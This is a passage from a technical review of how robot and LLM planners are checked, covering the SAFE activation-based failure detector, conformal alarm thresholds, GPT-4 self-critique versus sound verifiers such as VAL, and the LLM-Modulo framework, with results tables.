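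The planner could also ask a person for help. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that measures, among other things, whether a planner requests human help when it is uncertain. Asking would help when the view of the gripper is blurry, but it might not help with the tomato, because a model can be wrong about an object without being uncertain.

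### SAFE and the action model's activations

An action model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it turns camera images into motor commands. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) examined whether activations differ between successful and failed attempts. In a plot of the last-layer activations of one action model, π0-FAST, during ten simulated household tasks, those from failed attempts fell in the same region, even when the tasks were different. In one attempt, the activations entered that region after the robot dropped a pot.

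SAFE is a small neural network, one or two layers deep, that learns to recognise such activations. Let $e_\tau$ be the activations at step $\tau$. In the simpler of two versions, the network $g$ turns them into one number, the function $\sigma$ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1, and the failure score is the running total:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau)).$$

For training, each attempt has a single label that records whether the robot failed or succeeded. The label determines the attempt's loss, and training minimises the total over all attempts:

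$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} \sum_t (t - s_t) & \text{if the robot failed,} \\ \sum_t s_t & \text{if it succeeded.} \end{cases}$$

The first case raises the scores of failed attempts towards their maximum, $t$, and the second lowers the scores of successful attempts towards 0. The other version uses an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier steps, and gives a score between 0 and 1.

Labelling takes little work because nobody has to mark the moment at which an attempt went wrong, but the good beginning of a failed attempt also counts as failure. Successful attempts begin in much the same way, so the network receives conflicting targets for the early steps and presumably learns most from the later ones, where the activations differ.

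SAFE is separate from the planner but relies on the action model's activations, so it has no independent view of the scene. Because its training labels come from actual outcomes, it can learn that certain activations tend to precede failure, even if the action model carries on regardless. But it evaluates the action model's attempt at whatever instruction it received. If the planner wrongly sends the arm to the tomato and the arm picks it up smoothly, SAFE is unlikely to raise an alarm.

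### SAFE's detection results

Gu and colleagues tested SAFE with several action models in two simulators, LIBERO and SimplerEnv. They trained it on some tasks and held out others, for example three of the ten in LIBERO. The table gives the average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. (The first row covers only two of the four simulated settings, because it doesn't apply to the others.)

| Failure score | Tasks used in training | Held-out tasks |
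|---|---|---|
| Action model's uncertainty about its own output | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement about the gripper among ten sampled actions | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Distance to stored activations | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| SAFE, with memory | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| SAFE, running total | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The action model's uncertainty is a poor predictor of failure, much like the language models' confidence in their own success. The third method does fairly well without training a network. It stores activations from past attempts and checks whether new ones are closer to those from failures or successes. Most of the useful information is therefore already in the activations, and SAFE's trained network scores 3 to 4 points higher on held-out tasks.

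SAFE didn't score highest in every comparison. With π0-FAST in LIBERO, a method that samples ten actions at each step and checks whether successive plans agree scored slightly higher on held-out tasks, 0.85 against 0.84. But drawing ten samples made π0-FAST 2.21 times slower, while SAFE added less than a millisecond.

Gu and colleagues also ran π0-FAST on a real arm for 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. The running-total version of SAFE had the best AUROC of the methods they tried. In one of the failures they show, SAFE raised its alarm after the robot had frozen, and in another, after an object had slipped out of the gripper.

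The AUROC figures use the highest score over the entire attempt, so they give no credit for an early warning. Gu and colleagues measure timing separately, as the fraction of the attempt that has passed when the score first crosses a threshold, averaged over failed attempts. A failure that the detector never catches counts as 1. If a detector caught eight of ten failures exactly halfway through and missed the other two, its detection time would be

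$$\frac{8 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 1}{10} = 0.6.$$

A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones, so the results form a curve of possible trade-offs. SAFE had the best curves in two of the four simulated settings and matched the best alternative in the other two. Gu and colleagues also marked by hand when each failure happened, and concluded that SAFE can raise an alarm early in an attempt, potentially before the failure. A warning is more useful before a slip than after it, but in the examples from the real robot the warnings came after.

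### Setting the alarm threshold

SAFE sets its threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past successes to limit false alarms. In the simplest form, the robot completes 99 successful runs and an engineer records the highest failure score in each. For a false-alarm target of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these 99 scores. In general, with $n$ successful runs and a target of $\alpha$, it is the $k$-th smallest score, where

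$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

If the next run is also a success and comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top five, which has a probability of 5%. This probability holds for any distribution of scores, even if the detector is bad.

SAFE's own threshold changes over time, because a score that is normal late in a run may be a sign of failure at the start. The guarantee has the same form as before, which is that a new successful run's score stays below the threshold at every step with probability $1-\alpha$.

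The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 runs, the true rate for any one set will usually be between 2% and 10%. A 5% target also needs at least 19 successful runs, because with fewer the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores in the list.

This calculation uses no failed runs, so it can't limit how many failures the detector misses. For example, a detector that ignored the robot and output random numbers could be calibrated this way. It would raise an alarm in 5% of successful runs and 5% of failed ones, so it would miss 95% of failures and still meet the guarantee.

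The chance that an alarm is real depends on how often the robot fails, so a 5% false-alarm rate doesn't mean that 95% of alarms are real. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 runs fail and the detector catches 60 of them. It also raises false alarms on 5% of the 900 successful runs, or 45 runs, so only 60 of the 105 alarms (57%) are real. If a robot rarely fails, most alarms could be false even when the calibration works as intended.

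### Calibration when the scene changes

The guarantee requires new successful runs to resemble the calibration runs. SAFE's main test may already fall short of this condition, because Gu and colleagues calibrate on familiar tasks and test on held-out ones. Changes in a kitchen, such as a new lamp or a cluttered counter, could also shift the failure scores. If they raise the scores of successful runs, a 5% false-alarm rate could become 20%. If they lower the scores of failed runs, the detector will miss more failures.

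Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested SAFE under such changes, including clutter, new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. Their remedy is to place distracting objects in the scene or paraphrase the instruction beforehand, run the action model again, and use the new runs both to train the detector and to set its threshold.

The table shows F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures caught. The first column of scores is for a rule that labels every run a failure.

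| Action model | Always "failure" | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every row, but with π0 on the real arm both scored lower than a rule that labels every run a failure. That rule has no practical use because it would stop every run. It scores well because more than half of those runs failed and F1 doesn't count successful runs that are correctly left alone. Still, SAFE's score of 0.41 suggests that it missed most of the failures. SAFE had only 14 successful runs for calibration in that setting, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate as low as 5%.

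These scores are also averages over nine false-alarm targets, from 10% to 90%, and few operators would accept the higher ones. Rajaprakash and colleagues also report an AUROC, which rose from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0 on the real arm. It isn't comparable with SAFE's 0.78, because they compute it from those nine thresholds alone, so a rule that always predicts failure scores 0 instead of the usual 0.5. The comparison is good evidence that varied data helps when conditions change, but weaker evidence of how far the actual false-alarm rate drifts from its target.

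A detector trained entirely in simulation, with its threshold set on varied real runs, did better than one trained and calibrated only on the smaller set of real runs. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee, and that changes unlike those they included may still cause problems.

Navasardyan and colleagues mention two other monitors: Foresight, which reads a world model's activations and adapts its threshold, and VLA-FAIL, which combines an activation score with a check on whether successive planned movements agree. All of these monitors depend on a particular action model, so replacing that model means collecting new runs and calibrating the monitor again. They also need access to the model's internals, which users of a closed model don't have.

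A video judge like ER 2 avoids both problems, and the two approaches can work together. In Sentinel, which Navasardyan and colleagues also describe, a statistical check tests the planned movements for erratic behaviour while a vision-language model monitors for a lack of progress. The model might catch an arm that moves smoothly but never reaches the apple, which the statistical check could miss.

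## Self-critique compared with a sound verifier

When Gemini Robotics ER 2 judges one of its own decisions, it has new video to use. A language model that checks its own written plan rereads the same rules and starting description it used to write the plan. Many researchers still expected self-critique to work, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) and *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this with GPT-4, then a leading model. Both papers compared GPT-4's own critique with a sound verifier and kept the rest of the system the same.

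### GPT-4 as its own critic

In both experiments, GPT-4 wrote an answer, and then either GPT-4 or a program judged it. If the verdict was "wrong", GPT-4 received the critique and tried again. The loop stopped at the first accepted answer or after 15 rounds.

Valmeekam and colleagues used 100 problems from Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Their sound verifier was VAL, a program that checks PDDL plans. GPT-4 solved 40% of the problems in one attempt, 55% when it critiqued its own plans and 88% when VAL checked them.

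Stechly and colleagues added three tasks, each with 100 problems. In Game of 24, the model must combine four given numbers into an expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, it assigns colours to a network of points so that no two connected points share a colour. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with its terms replaced by unrelated words, so a plan might include the action "succumb", which requires "pain".

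| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | Sound verifier, first error named | Sound verifier, 15 guesses, no critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Self-critique helped only in Blocksworld. The drop from 5% to 3% could be chance, but the one from 16% to 2% could not.

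To see why, Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 judge a fixed set of answers to each task, some correct and some wrong. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Task | False accepts | False rejects | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10% | 21% | 0.84 |
| Graph colouring | 7% | 96% | 0.49 |
| Blocksworld | 19% | 15% | 0.83 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97% | 0.51 |

GPT-4 rejected almost every answer in two of the tasks. Its ordinary accuracy on those tasks was 72% and 80%, but only because most of the answers were wrong.

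Valmeekam and colleagues found the opposite problem in Blocksworld. GPT-4 rejected only 1 of 55 correct plans but accepted 38 of 45 wrong ones, a false-accept rate of 84%. Their counting method explains part of the difference from 19%. They counted only the final plan from each loop, and wrong plans that GPT-4 rejected had usually been replaced by then. Still, 38 of the 92 plans that GPT-4 accepted were wrong, and this figure matters most to someone about to run an accepted plan.

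### How the loop loses a correct answer

Suppose GPT-4 colours a graph correctly in the first round. As critic, it then wrongly claims that two red points are connected. As solver, it recolours one of them and creates a real conflict. The loop may accept the new colouring, or it may run out of rounds and return the last one. A sound verifier would have accepted the first colouring and ended the loop, so adding one can't make the result worse than a single attempt.

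Let $q$ be the chance that an answer is correct, $r$ the false-reject rate and $f$ the false-accept rate. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{q(1-r)}{q(1-r) + (1-q)f}.$$

A sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer ($f = 0$), so every answer it accepts is correct. When GPT-4 checks its own graph colourings, with $q = 0.16$, $r = 0.958$ and $f = 0.065$, 11% of the answers it accepts are correct, compared with 16% when nothing is checked.

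Wrong verdicts alone probably don't explain the fall to 2%, though. If every round had the same 16% chance of producing a correct answer, the loop would still get about 13% right with these error rates. The later answers must have been worse than the first ones, and misleading critiques are a likely reason.

### Judging, writing and using a critique

In a self-critique loop, the model must judge whether an answer is correct, write a critique that would help fix it, and use that critique in the next attempt. GPT-4 could be bad at any one of these tasks and good at the others.

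GPT-4's written critiques were often false. Given 100 correct graph colourings, it cited a nonexistent connection between points in 72 of them and misstated a point's colour in 29. In Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 but still marked it wrong.

To test how well GPT-4 used a critique, Stechly and colleagues let the sound verifier write it and varied the detail. The critique said only that the answer was wrong, or also gave the first error or (except in Game of 24) every error. Their conclusion that the detail made very little difference holds for three tasks but not for Blocksworld, where success was 60% with a bare "wrong", 87% with the first error and 83% with all errors. The earlier experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues found a similar pattern on 50 problems, with 74% success for a bare verdict and 86% for either kind of detail. So GPT-4 could use an accurate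 critique in ordinary planning, the task closest to a robot's.

The last column of the first table shows results without any critique. GPT-4 received the same prompt repeatedly, with no record of its earlier attempts, until the verifier accepted an answer. This did about as well as detailed critique in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, and with 25 guesses it did better in Game of 24 (42%). In Blocksworld, 25 guesses reached 72%, well short of the 87% reached with critique.

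Blind guesses can work with a sound verifier because only one of the 15 answers has to be correct. If guesses were independent and each had probability $q$ of being correct, $k$ of them would solve a problem with probability $1-(1-q)^k$, or 93% for graph colouring with 15 guesses. The real figure was 40%, because some graphs are much harder than others and more guesses don't help much with those. The verifier is essential, because when Stechly and colleagues instead took the most common of 15 answers, success was about the same as for one attempt, at 14% in graph colouring and 42% in Blocksworld.

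Guessing repeatedly also takes little compute, since the prompt doesn't grow with each failure. But it suits plans that a program can check before the robot acts. It is impractical when the robot has to test each guess physically, such as by trying 15 grasps on an apple and dropping it each time one fails.

### What has changed since GPT-4

These results no longer reflect how well current models write plans. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without planning software, solved about 97% of problems across four sets, including Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-4 had solved 4% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems it was given. A model that is nearly always right on problems of this size has little need for a critic.

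Self-critique has improved too. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate in Blocksworld from 49.8% to 89.3% with no outside verifier. With perfect verdicts from VAL, the rate was 91.5%. Their prompt has the model look up each action's preconditions, check whether they hold and write out the resulting state before moving to the next action. The 89.3% result also relied on a majority vote among five critiques of each plan.

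The instructions turned out to matter a great deal. On larger problems, with up to seven blocks, the prompt raised success from about 56% to 79.5%. After Bohnet and colleagues removed the written rules and the demand to check every action, and asked only for general reasoning about the plan, it reached 57.5%. Self-critique worked when the model did by hand what VAL does by program. Even then, false accepts remained the most common error, and perfect verdicts would have brought success to 92.7%. (A step-by-step prompt had not rescued GPT-4 in Blocksworld, where Stechly and colleagues got 53% with it and 55% without, so a better model or better instructions must also have helped.)

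Gemini 1.5 Pro was not trained to work through a problem at length before answering, as reasoning models are. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest comparison for reasoning models, with 37 open models on nine sets of puzzles and questions. It measures a judge by the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share that would have been correct without the judge. By that measure, GPT-4's gain on graph colouring would be 11% minus 16%, or −5 points.

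Reasoning models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of unrelated models. The training that made them better solvers also made them accept more of their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases like "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for two older families. If they do check as they solve, they have already missed the remaining errors once and are likely to miss them again.

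*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether models are more lenient with their own errors than with those of other models. Six models judged the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written them, and all six were more likely to accept their own. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher for a judge's own errors. At those odds, a judge that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

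The pattern is less clear in mathematics. According to *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions, but Gemini's errors were also the hardest for GPT-5 to detect. Some apparent self-favouritism may therefore come from errors that are hard for any judge to detect.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained to check their own solutions became much more accurate at checking both their own and another model's. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters and found that plan validation improves with model size and longer reasoning. But asking a model for its verdict may not be the best way to extract the information it has about whether an answer is correct. A simple classifier that Huang, Zhang and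 colleagues trained on the models' internal activations judged answers correctly 66% of the time, while the models' stated verdicts were right 50% of the time. SAFE uses a similar gap in robot controllers.

Adding a critic to an agent still doesn't reliably help. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, gave four models planning tasks in ordinary words and checked every action against a hidden PDDL model. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a whole plan at once, but at most 40% when it acted step by step and any impossible action ended the attempt. Neither a critic nor a memory of earlier reflections improved on the basic agent. The systems also recognised fewer than 10% of the unsolvable tasks. A household planner with the same weakness would go on searching for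 an apple in a house that has none. (At least one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was old and small, so the best current models may do better.)

The case for an independent judge has therefore become narrower since 2023. A strong model can check a plan well if it has the rules and goes through them one by one. But it can't provide a second opinion with different blind spots, which matters most for errors that its own reasoning misses. A judge from another model family gives some protection against those errors, and a sound verifier gives more because its verdict doesn't depend on how plausible the plan looks.

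### Does a simulated outcome tell a model anything new?

Some agents check actions by having the model predict what would happen after each option, then choosing the best one based on those predictions. Any improvement could come from the model's knowledge of the environment, as developers usually conclude, or from the extra text about each option. Comparing the agent with and without predictions can't show which one helped, because removing the predictions also removes the extra text.

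Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, therefore borrowed the idea of a placebo from medicine. They took 1,590 decisions from ALFWorld, each with four possible actions, one of which could not be carried out. A planning program determined which action was best. The language model rated each action from 1 to 9 after reading a short note about it, and only the note changed between conditions. This table gives the share of decisions in which the best action got the top rating:

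| Note about each action | Llama 8B | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Neutral text of the same length | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| The model's own simulation | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Own simulations, shuffled among the actions | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| True result, with success and failure swapped | 57.9% | 77.8% | 75.5% |
| True result | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

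The models clearly used the notes, since true notes improved their performance and false ones worsened it. But their own simulations helped them no more than neutral filler did.

Most of the explanation is whether the model knows that an action is impossible. Llama lacked this knowledge and simulated 86% of the impossible actions as if they had worked. Qwen and Gemma made this mistake only about a quarter of the time, but the impossible actions they spotted were mostly ones they would have rated last anyway, so they were already using this knowledge.

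Simulations from a different model could improve accuracy, but only if that model was better informed than the one it was helping. Qwen's simulations raised Llama's accuracy by 5.0 points but did not help Gemma, which was about as good as Qwen at recognising impossible actions. Llama's simulations made both larger models worse.

Over whole tasks, the result was quite different. Qwen completed 81.3% of 134 household tasks when it rated actions alone, 90.3% with its own simulations and 88.8% with true results. The simulations helped even though they were often wrong. When Qwen followed a prediction that the object it wanted was in a certain place, the object was there only 32% of the time. A note that only repeated what the agent had last seen at each place raised success to 87.3%. Chen and Chen conclude that simulating an action reminds the model of things it knows but would otherwise have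 to find in a long history.

The evidence for this is better for Qwen than for Gemma. Gemma's simulations added 6.0 points and the reminders added only 1.5, which could be chance. Gemma completed 77.6% of the tasks when it acted without rating anything and 76.9% with simulations, so the simulations only undid the harm from the rating step. All the episodes used a single random seed.

A self-simulation may be useful as a memory aid, but it is not a check. If the model wrongly treats the fridge as open, its simulation will show the gripper reaching the apple.

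### Agents with an accurate simulator

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine vision-language models a simulator that was never wrong. On four kinds of task, including navigation, moving objects with a robot arm and a box-pushing puzzle, an agent could try an action in a copy of the environment before doing it for real.

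Average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Some models rarely used the simulator. GPT-5 did so in 21% of cases, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 7%. Using it more was no cure, since Llama 4 Maverick consulted it in nearly every case and dropped from 35% to 27%. When Qian and colleagues made simulation compulsory, average results were worse still. Agents often got stuck in loops or kept replanning without acting. (In the published procedure, a simulated action also uses up one of the agent's limited turns, which may account for some of the loss.)

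These models are no longer the best available, and newer ones may use such a tool more sensibly. But the agent here had to decide when to look, what to try and what to do with the answer, whereas in the placebo experiment, where all three models chose better, a program looked up the true result of every option and put it next to that option. It is safer for the surrounding program to run the check every time and block any action that fails it, so that the benefit doesn't depend on the planner judging when it needs help.

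## LLM-Modulo and plans that must pass sound verifiers

In LLM-Modulo, a language model proposes whole plans but doesn't decide whether they get checked. Other programs check every plan, and none reaches the user or the robot until it passes. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models can't plan on their own, but can contribute to reliable plans if a sound verifier must approve each one. Newer models have largely overturned the first claim, but the second doesn't depend on it.

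### The loop

The checking programs are called critics. A typical version of the loop works like this:

1. The language model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. A format critic checks that the other programs can read the plan. If they can't, the model has to fix the format first.
3. Hard critics check whether the plan is correct, for example whether every action is possible and the total cost is within budget. VAL, the PDDL plan checker from the self-critique experiments, can serve as a hard critic, and so can a simulator.
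4. Soft critics, which are optional, judge matters of style, such as whether the plan suits the user's preferences.
5. If the plan passes, the program returns it. Otherwise a controller combines the complaints into a new prompt, and the model tries again.
6. The loop ends when a plan passes or the budget runs out, which was after 10 or 15 rounds in the main experiments.

A language model can act as a soft critic, because a mistake about style can't let an incorrect plan through. It can also translate the plan into whatever format a critic needs. The critics may return just "try again", one error, all the errors or a suggested repair. The controller can ask for a different kind of plan if the model seems stuck.

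People help write the rules once for each domain and clarify the request once for each problem, but they take no part in the repeated drafting and checking of plans. Kambhampati and colleagues leave them out because checking every draft would take too much of a person's time, and because someone who keeps pointing out errors may end up doing the planning for the model.

People also make unreliable verifiers. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues gave 48 people a block-stacking problem along with GPT-4's suggested plan. Three accepted a wrong suggestion, and two submitted it as their answer. The group was not significantly more accurate than 49 people who had no suggestions.

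### Soundness and completeness

A planning system is sound if every plan it returns is correct. In LLM-Modulo, this property comes entirely from the hard critics. Let $H_1, \dots, H_m$ be the hard critics, each giving 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The loop returns a plan $p$ only if

$$H_1(p) = H_2(p) = \dots = H_m(p) = 1.$$

If each critic is sound and together they cover every requirement, the returned plan is correct under the critics' rules, even if the language model generates candidate plans at random. The returned plan may violate any requirement that no critic covers.

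A system is complete if it finds a correct plan whenever one exists. Critics can't provide this, because they can only judge what the language model proposes. If the model never writes a correct plan, the loop will reject candidates until the budget is gone. Running out of budget also doesn't show that the problem is impossible. A robot asked for an apple couldn't tell whether the apple was out of reach or the model had just failed to think of a way to get it. (A classical planner, which searches through possible action sequences by program, can in principle prove that no plan exists by exhausting the possibilities.)

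### Two blocks and a slip

VAL goes through a plan step by step, keeping a set of current facts, $s$. For each action $a$, it confirms that the preconditions are among those facts, $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and then deletes and adds facts to get the next state,

$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a).$$

Suppose block B is on block A, A is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. The language model proposes "pick up A, stack A on B". VAL rejects the first step because A is not clear, which means that something is on top of it. The controller puts this error into the next prompt, and the model repairs the plan:

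| Step | What must be true before it | State after it |
|---|---|---|
| unstack B from A | B is on A and clear; the gripper is empty | The gripper holds B; A is clear |
| put down B | The gripper holds B | Both blocks are on the table and clear; the gripper is empty |
| pick up A | A is on the table and clear; the gripper is empty | The gripper holds A; B is clear |
| stack A on B | The gripper holds A; B is clear | A is on B; the gripper is empty |

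VAL accepts this plan and the robot begins. In the third step, A slips out of the gripper and stays on the table. A program that only follows the approved plan will move the empty gripper over B, open it and finish.

VAL's certificate was correct, but it applies only if every action has its written effects. The slip broke that condition, so the certificate no longer shows where A will be.

To recover, the robot needs a success detector like the one in Inner Monologue. If the detector reports that the gripper is empty and A is on the table, VAL can check a new plan from that state. "Stack A on B" alone would fail, but "pick up A, stack A on B" would pass. VAL rejected this same plan at the start because B was then on top of A.

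A verifier for a robot can also check some of the geometry. In *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025), the language model's proposals go to a task-and-motion planning system, which works with both a list of actions and continuous values such as positions and grasps. Such a check could reject a grasp the arm can't reach.

### First results with blocks and packages

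Valmeekam and colleagues tested the loop with GPT-4 as the generator and VAL as the critic, allowing up to 15 rounds of feedback. They used Blocksworld, a renamed version called Mystery Blocksworld, and a Logistics domain in which trucks and planes deliver packages.

Kambhampati and colleagues cite results of 82% for Blocksworld, 70% for Logistics and about 10% for Mystery Blocksworld. Each test used 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed on its first attempt, so these percentages are the share of failures that feedback repaired, not overall success rates. The last column of this table estimates overall success, assuming that each set of 50 was typical of GPT-4's failures.

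| Domain | Solved at first attempt | Failures repaired | Average rounds when repaired | Estimated overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34.3% | 41 of 50 | 3.68 | 88% |
| Logistics | 14% | 35 of 50 | 3.31 | 74% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4.3% | 5 of 50 | 7.0 | 14% |

For Blocksworld, the estimate is $0.343 + 0.657 \times 0.82 = 0.88$. This matches the 88% that GPT-4 reached with VAL in the self-critique experiment, which counted all problems. For comparison, 39 of 50 people (78%) solved a randomly chosen Blocksworld problem without help.

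VAL's feedback was just as accurate in Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules as Blocksworld but different names. However, GPT-4 rarely proposed a plan that could pass. The loop was still sound, since any plan it returned was valid, but it usually returned none.

### Ten rounds of scheduling

In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) tested the loop on four scheduling tasks closer to everyday requests. Travel Planner has 180 requests for full itineraries, with flights, restaurants and rooms. Trip Planning has 1,600 problems about visiting several cities using direct flights. Meeting Planning has 1,000 problems about seeing as many friends as possible in the time available, and Calendar Scheduling has 1,000 about finding a time that suits everyone.

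The table compares one direct attempt with up to ten rounds of the loop.

| Task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel Planner | 2.78% → 15.00% | 8.33% → 23.89% | 4.44% → 25.00% |
| Trip Planning | 6.18% → 12.06% | 3.43% → 40.00% | 39.43% → 47.00% |
| Meeting Planning | 32.80% → 51.90% | 49.10% → 59.80% | 57.10% → 69.5% |
| Calendar Scheduling | 36.90% → 61.60% | 56.10% → 83.30% | 72.90% → 88.80% |

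The loop helped in every case, though some of the gain must come from having more attempts. In Travel Planner, GPT-4o produced acceptable plans for 43 requests with the loop, up from 15, which left 137 without one. The loop helped little on very hard problems. Of 200 trips with ten cities, GPT-4o planned none directly and six with the loop, while GPT-4o mini planned none either way.

Gundawar and colleagues then varied the feedback given to GPT-4o mini on Calendar Scheduling. The model consistently succeeded less often when told only that its plan was rejected than when given a full list of errors, but giving it just the first error worked about as well as the full list. GPT-4 had shown the same pattern in Blocksworld. Showing the model its earlier rejected plans also helped, though showing more than ten added little. Including the errors found in those plans made no significant difference.

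Changing how the model generated candidates had a larger effect. Calendar Scheduling success rose from 61.6% to 68.5% when the prompt asked the model to think step by step, and to 87.4% when the model wrote several candidates each time instead of one. In Travel Planner, deleting rooms from the prompt once a critic had ruled them out raised GPT-4o's success from 21.1% to 36.1% but barely helped GPT-4o mini. (The 21.1% differs slightly from the main table because it comes from a separate baseline run.) Proposing acceptable plans was the weakest part of the loop, and these changes made the model more likely to do so without making the critics stricter or more accurate.

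### What "guaranteed correct" means

Gundawar and colleagues describe every output of their system as "guaranteed correct". The system used the benchmarks' own evaluation code as its critics, so the program that approved a plan during the loop was essentially the program that scored it afterward. Any approved plan would therefore get full marks, and the experiment could not have revealed a false accept. The success rates measure how often the loop found a plan that satisfied the code, but the experiment didn't test whether the code captures what a traveller needs.

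The original Calendar Scheduling code assumed that each problem had only one right answer, so it would have rejected other good schedules. Gundawar and colleagues noticed that some problems had several right answers and changed the code to accept them all. In Meeting Planning, the goal is to see as many friends as possible, but the only critic besides the format check tests whether the meetings are feasible. A plan to see one friend when there was time for six could therefore be counted as correct.

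The guarantee also covers only what the critics in use check. Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, had already tried the loop on Travel Planner, where it raised GPT-4-Turbo's success from 4.4% to 20.6%. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, success was 5.0% with all the critics but 1.6% with only the critics for hard constraints, such as the budget. An itinerary that passes the budget critic could still include breakfast at a restaurant that isn't in the data.

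The results also list GPT-4-Turbo as delivering a plan for 100% of the requests, although only 20.6% of the plans passed. The benchmark's count therefore seems to include the last draft even when the critics rejected it. A deployed system has to withhold that draft and report that it has no answer, or the user loses the guarantee.

### Can language models plan?

The evidence that language models can't plan was strong in early 2024. GPT-4 produced valid plans for only about 12% of problems on average across domains. Claude 3 Opus did best in Blocksworld, with 59.3%, but without a worked example it solved none of 600 problems in Mystery Blocksworld, which renames the actions. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, so Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were probably retrieving familiar plans. They also argued that a system that takes constant time to produce each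 word can't be doing principled reasoning, because some problems need much more computation than others.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested newer models on much harder problems. Its benchmark has up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than 1,000 steps, whereas the older one had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 steps. The new benchmark covers eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 45 newly generated tasks in each. Every language model had one attempt per task, without tools, and VAL checked the result. The comparison includes three classical planners, two of them winners at that competition, each limited to 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

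A second version of each task replaced every name with a random string. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved.

| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
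| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

This refutes the general claim. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the classical planners, and when names were randomized it still came within three tasks of the best one. Newer models have since been released and may well do better.

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the domains from their structure despite the random names, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. But the number of tasks it solved fell by seven both in those four domains (from 104 to 97) and in the four it didn't recognise (from 141 to 134), so familiarity can't explain most of its success.

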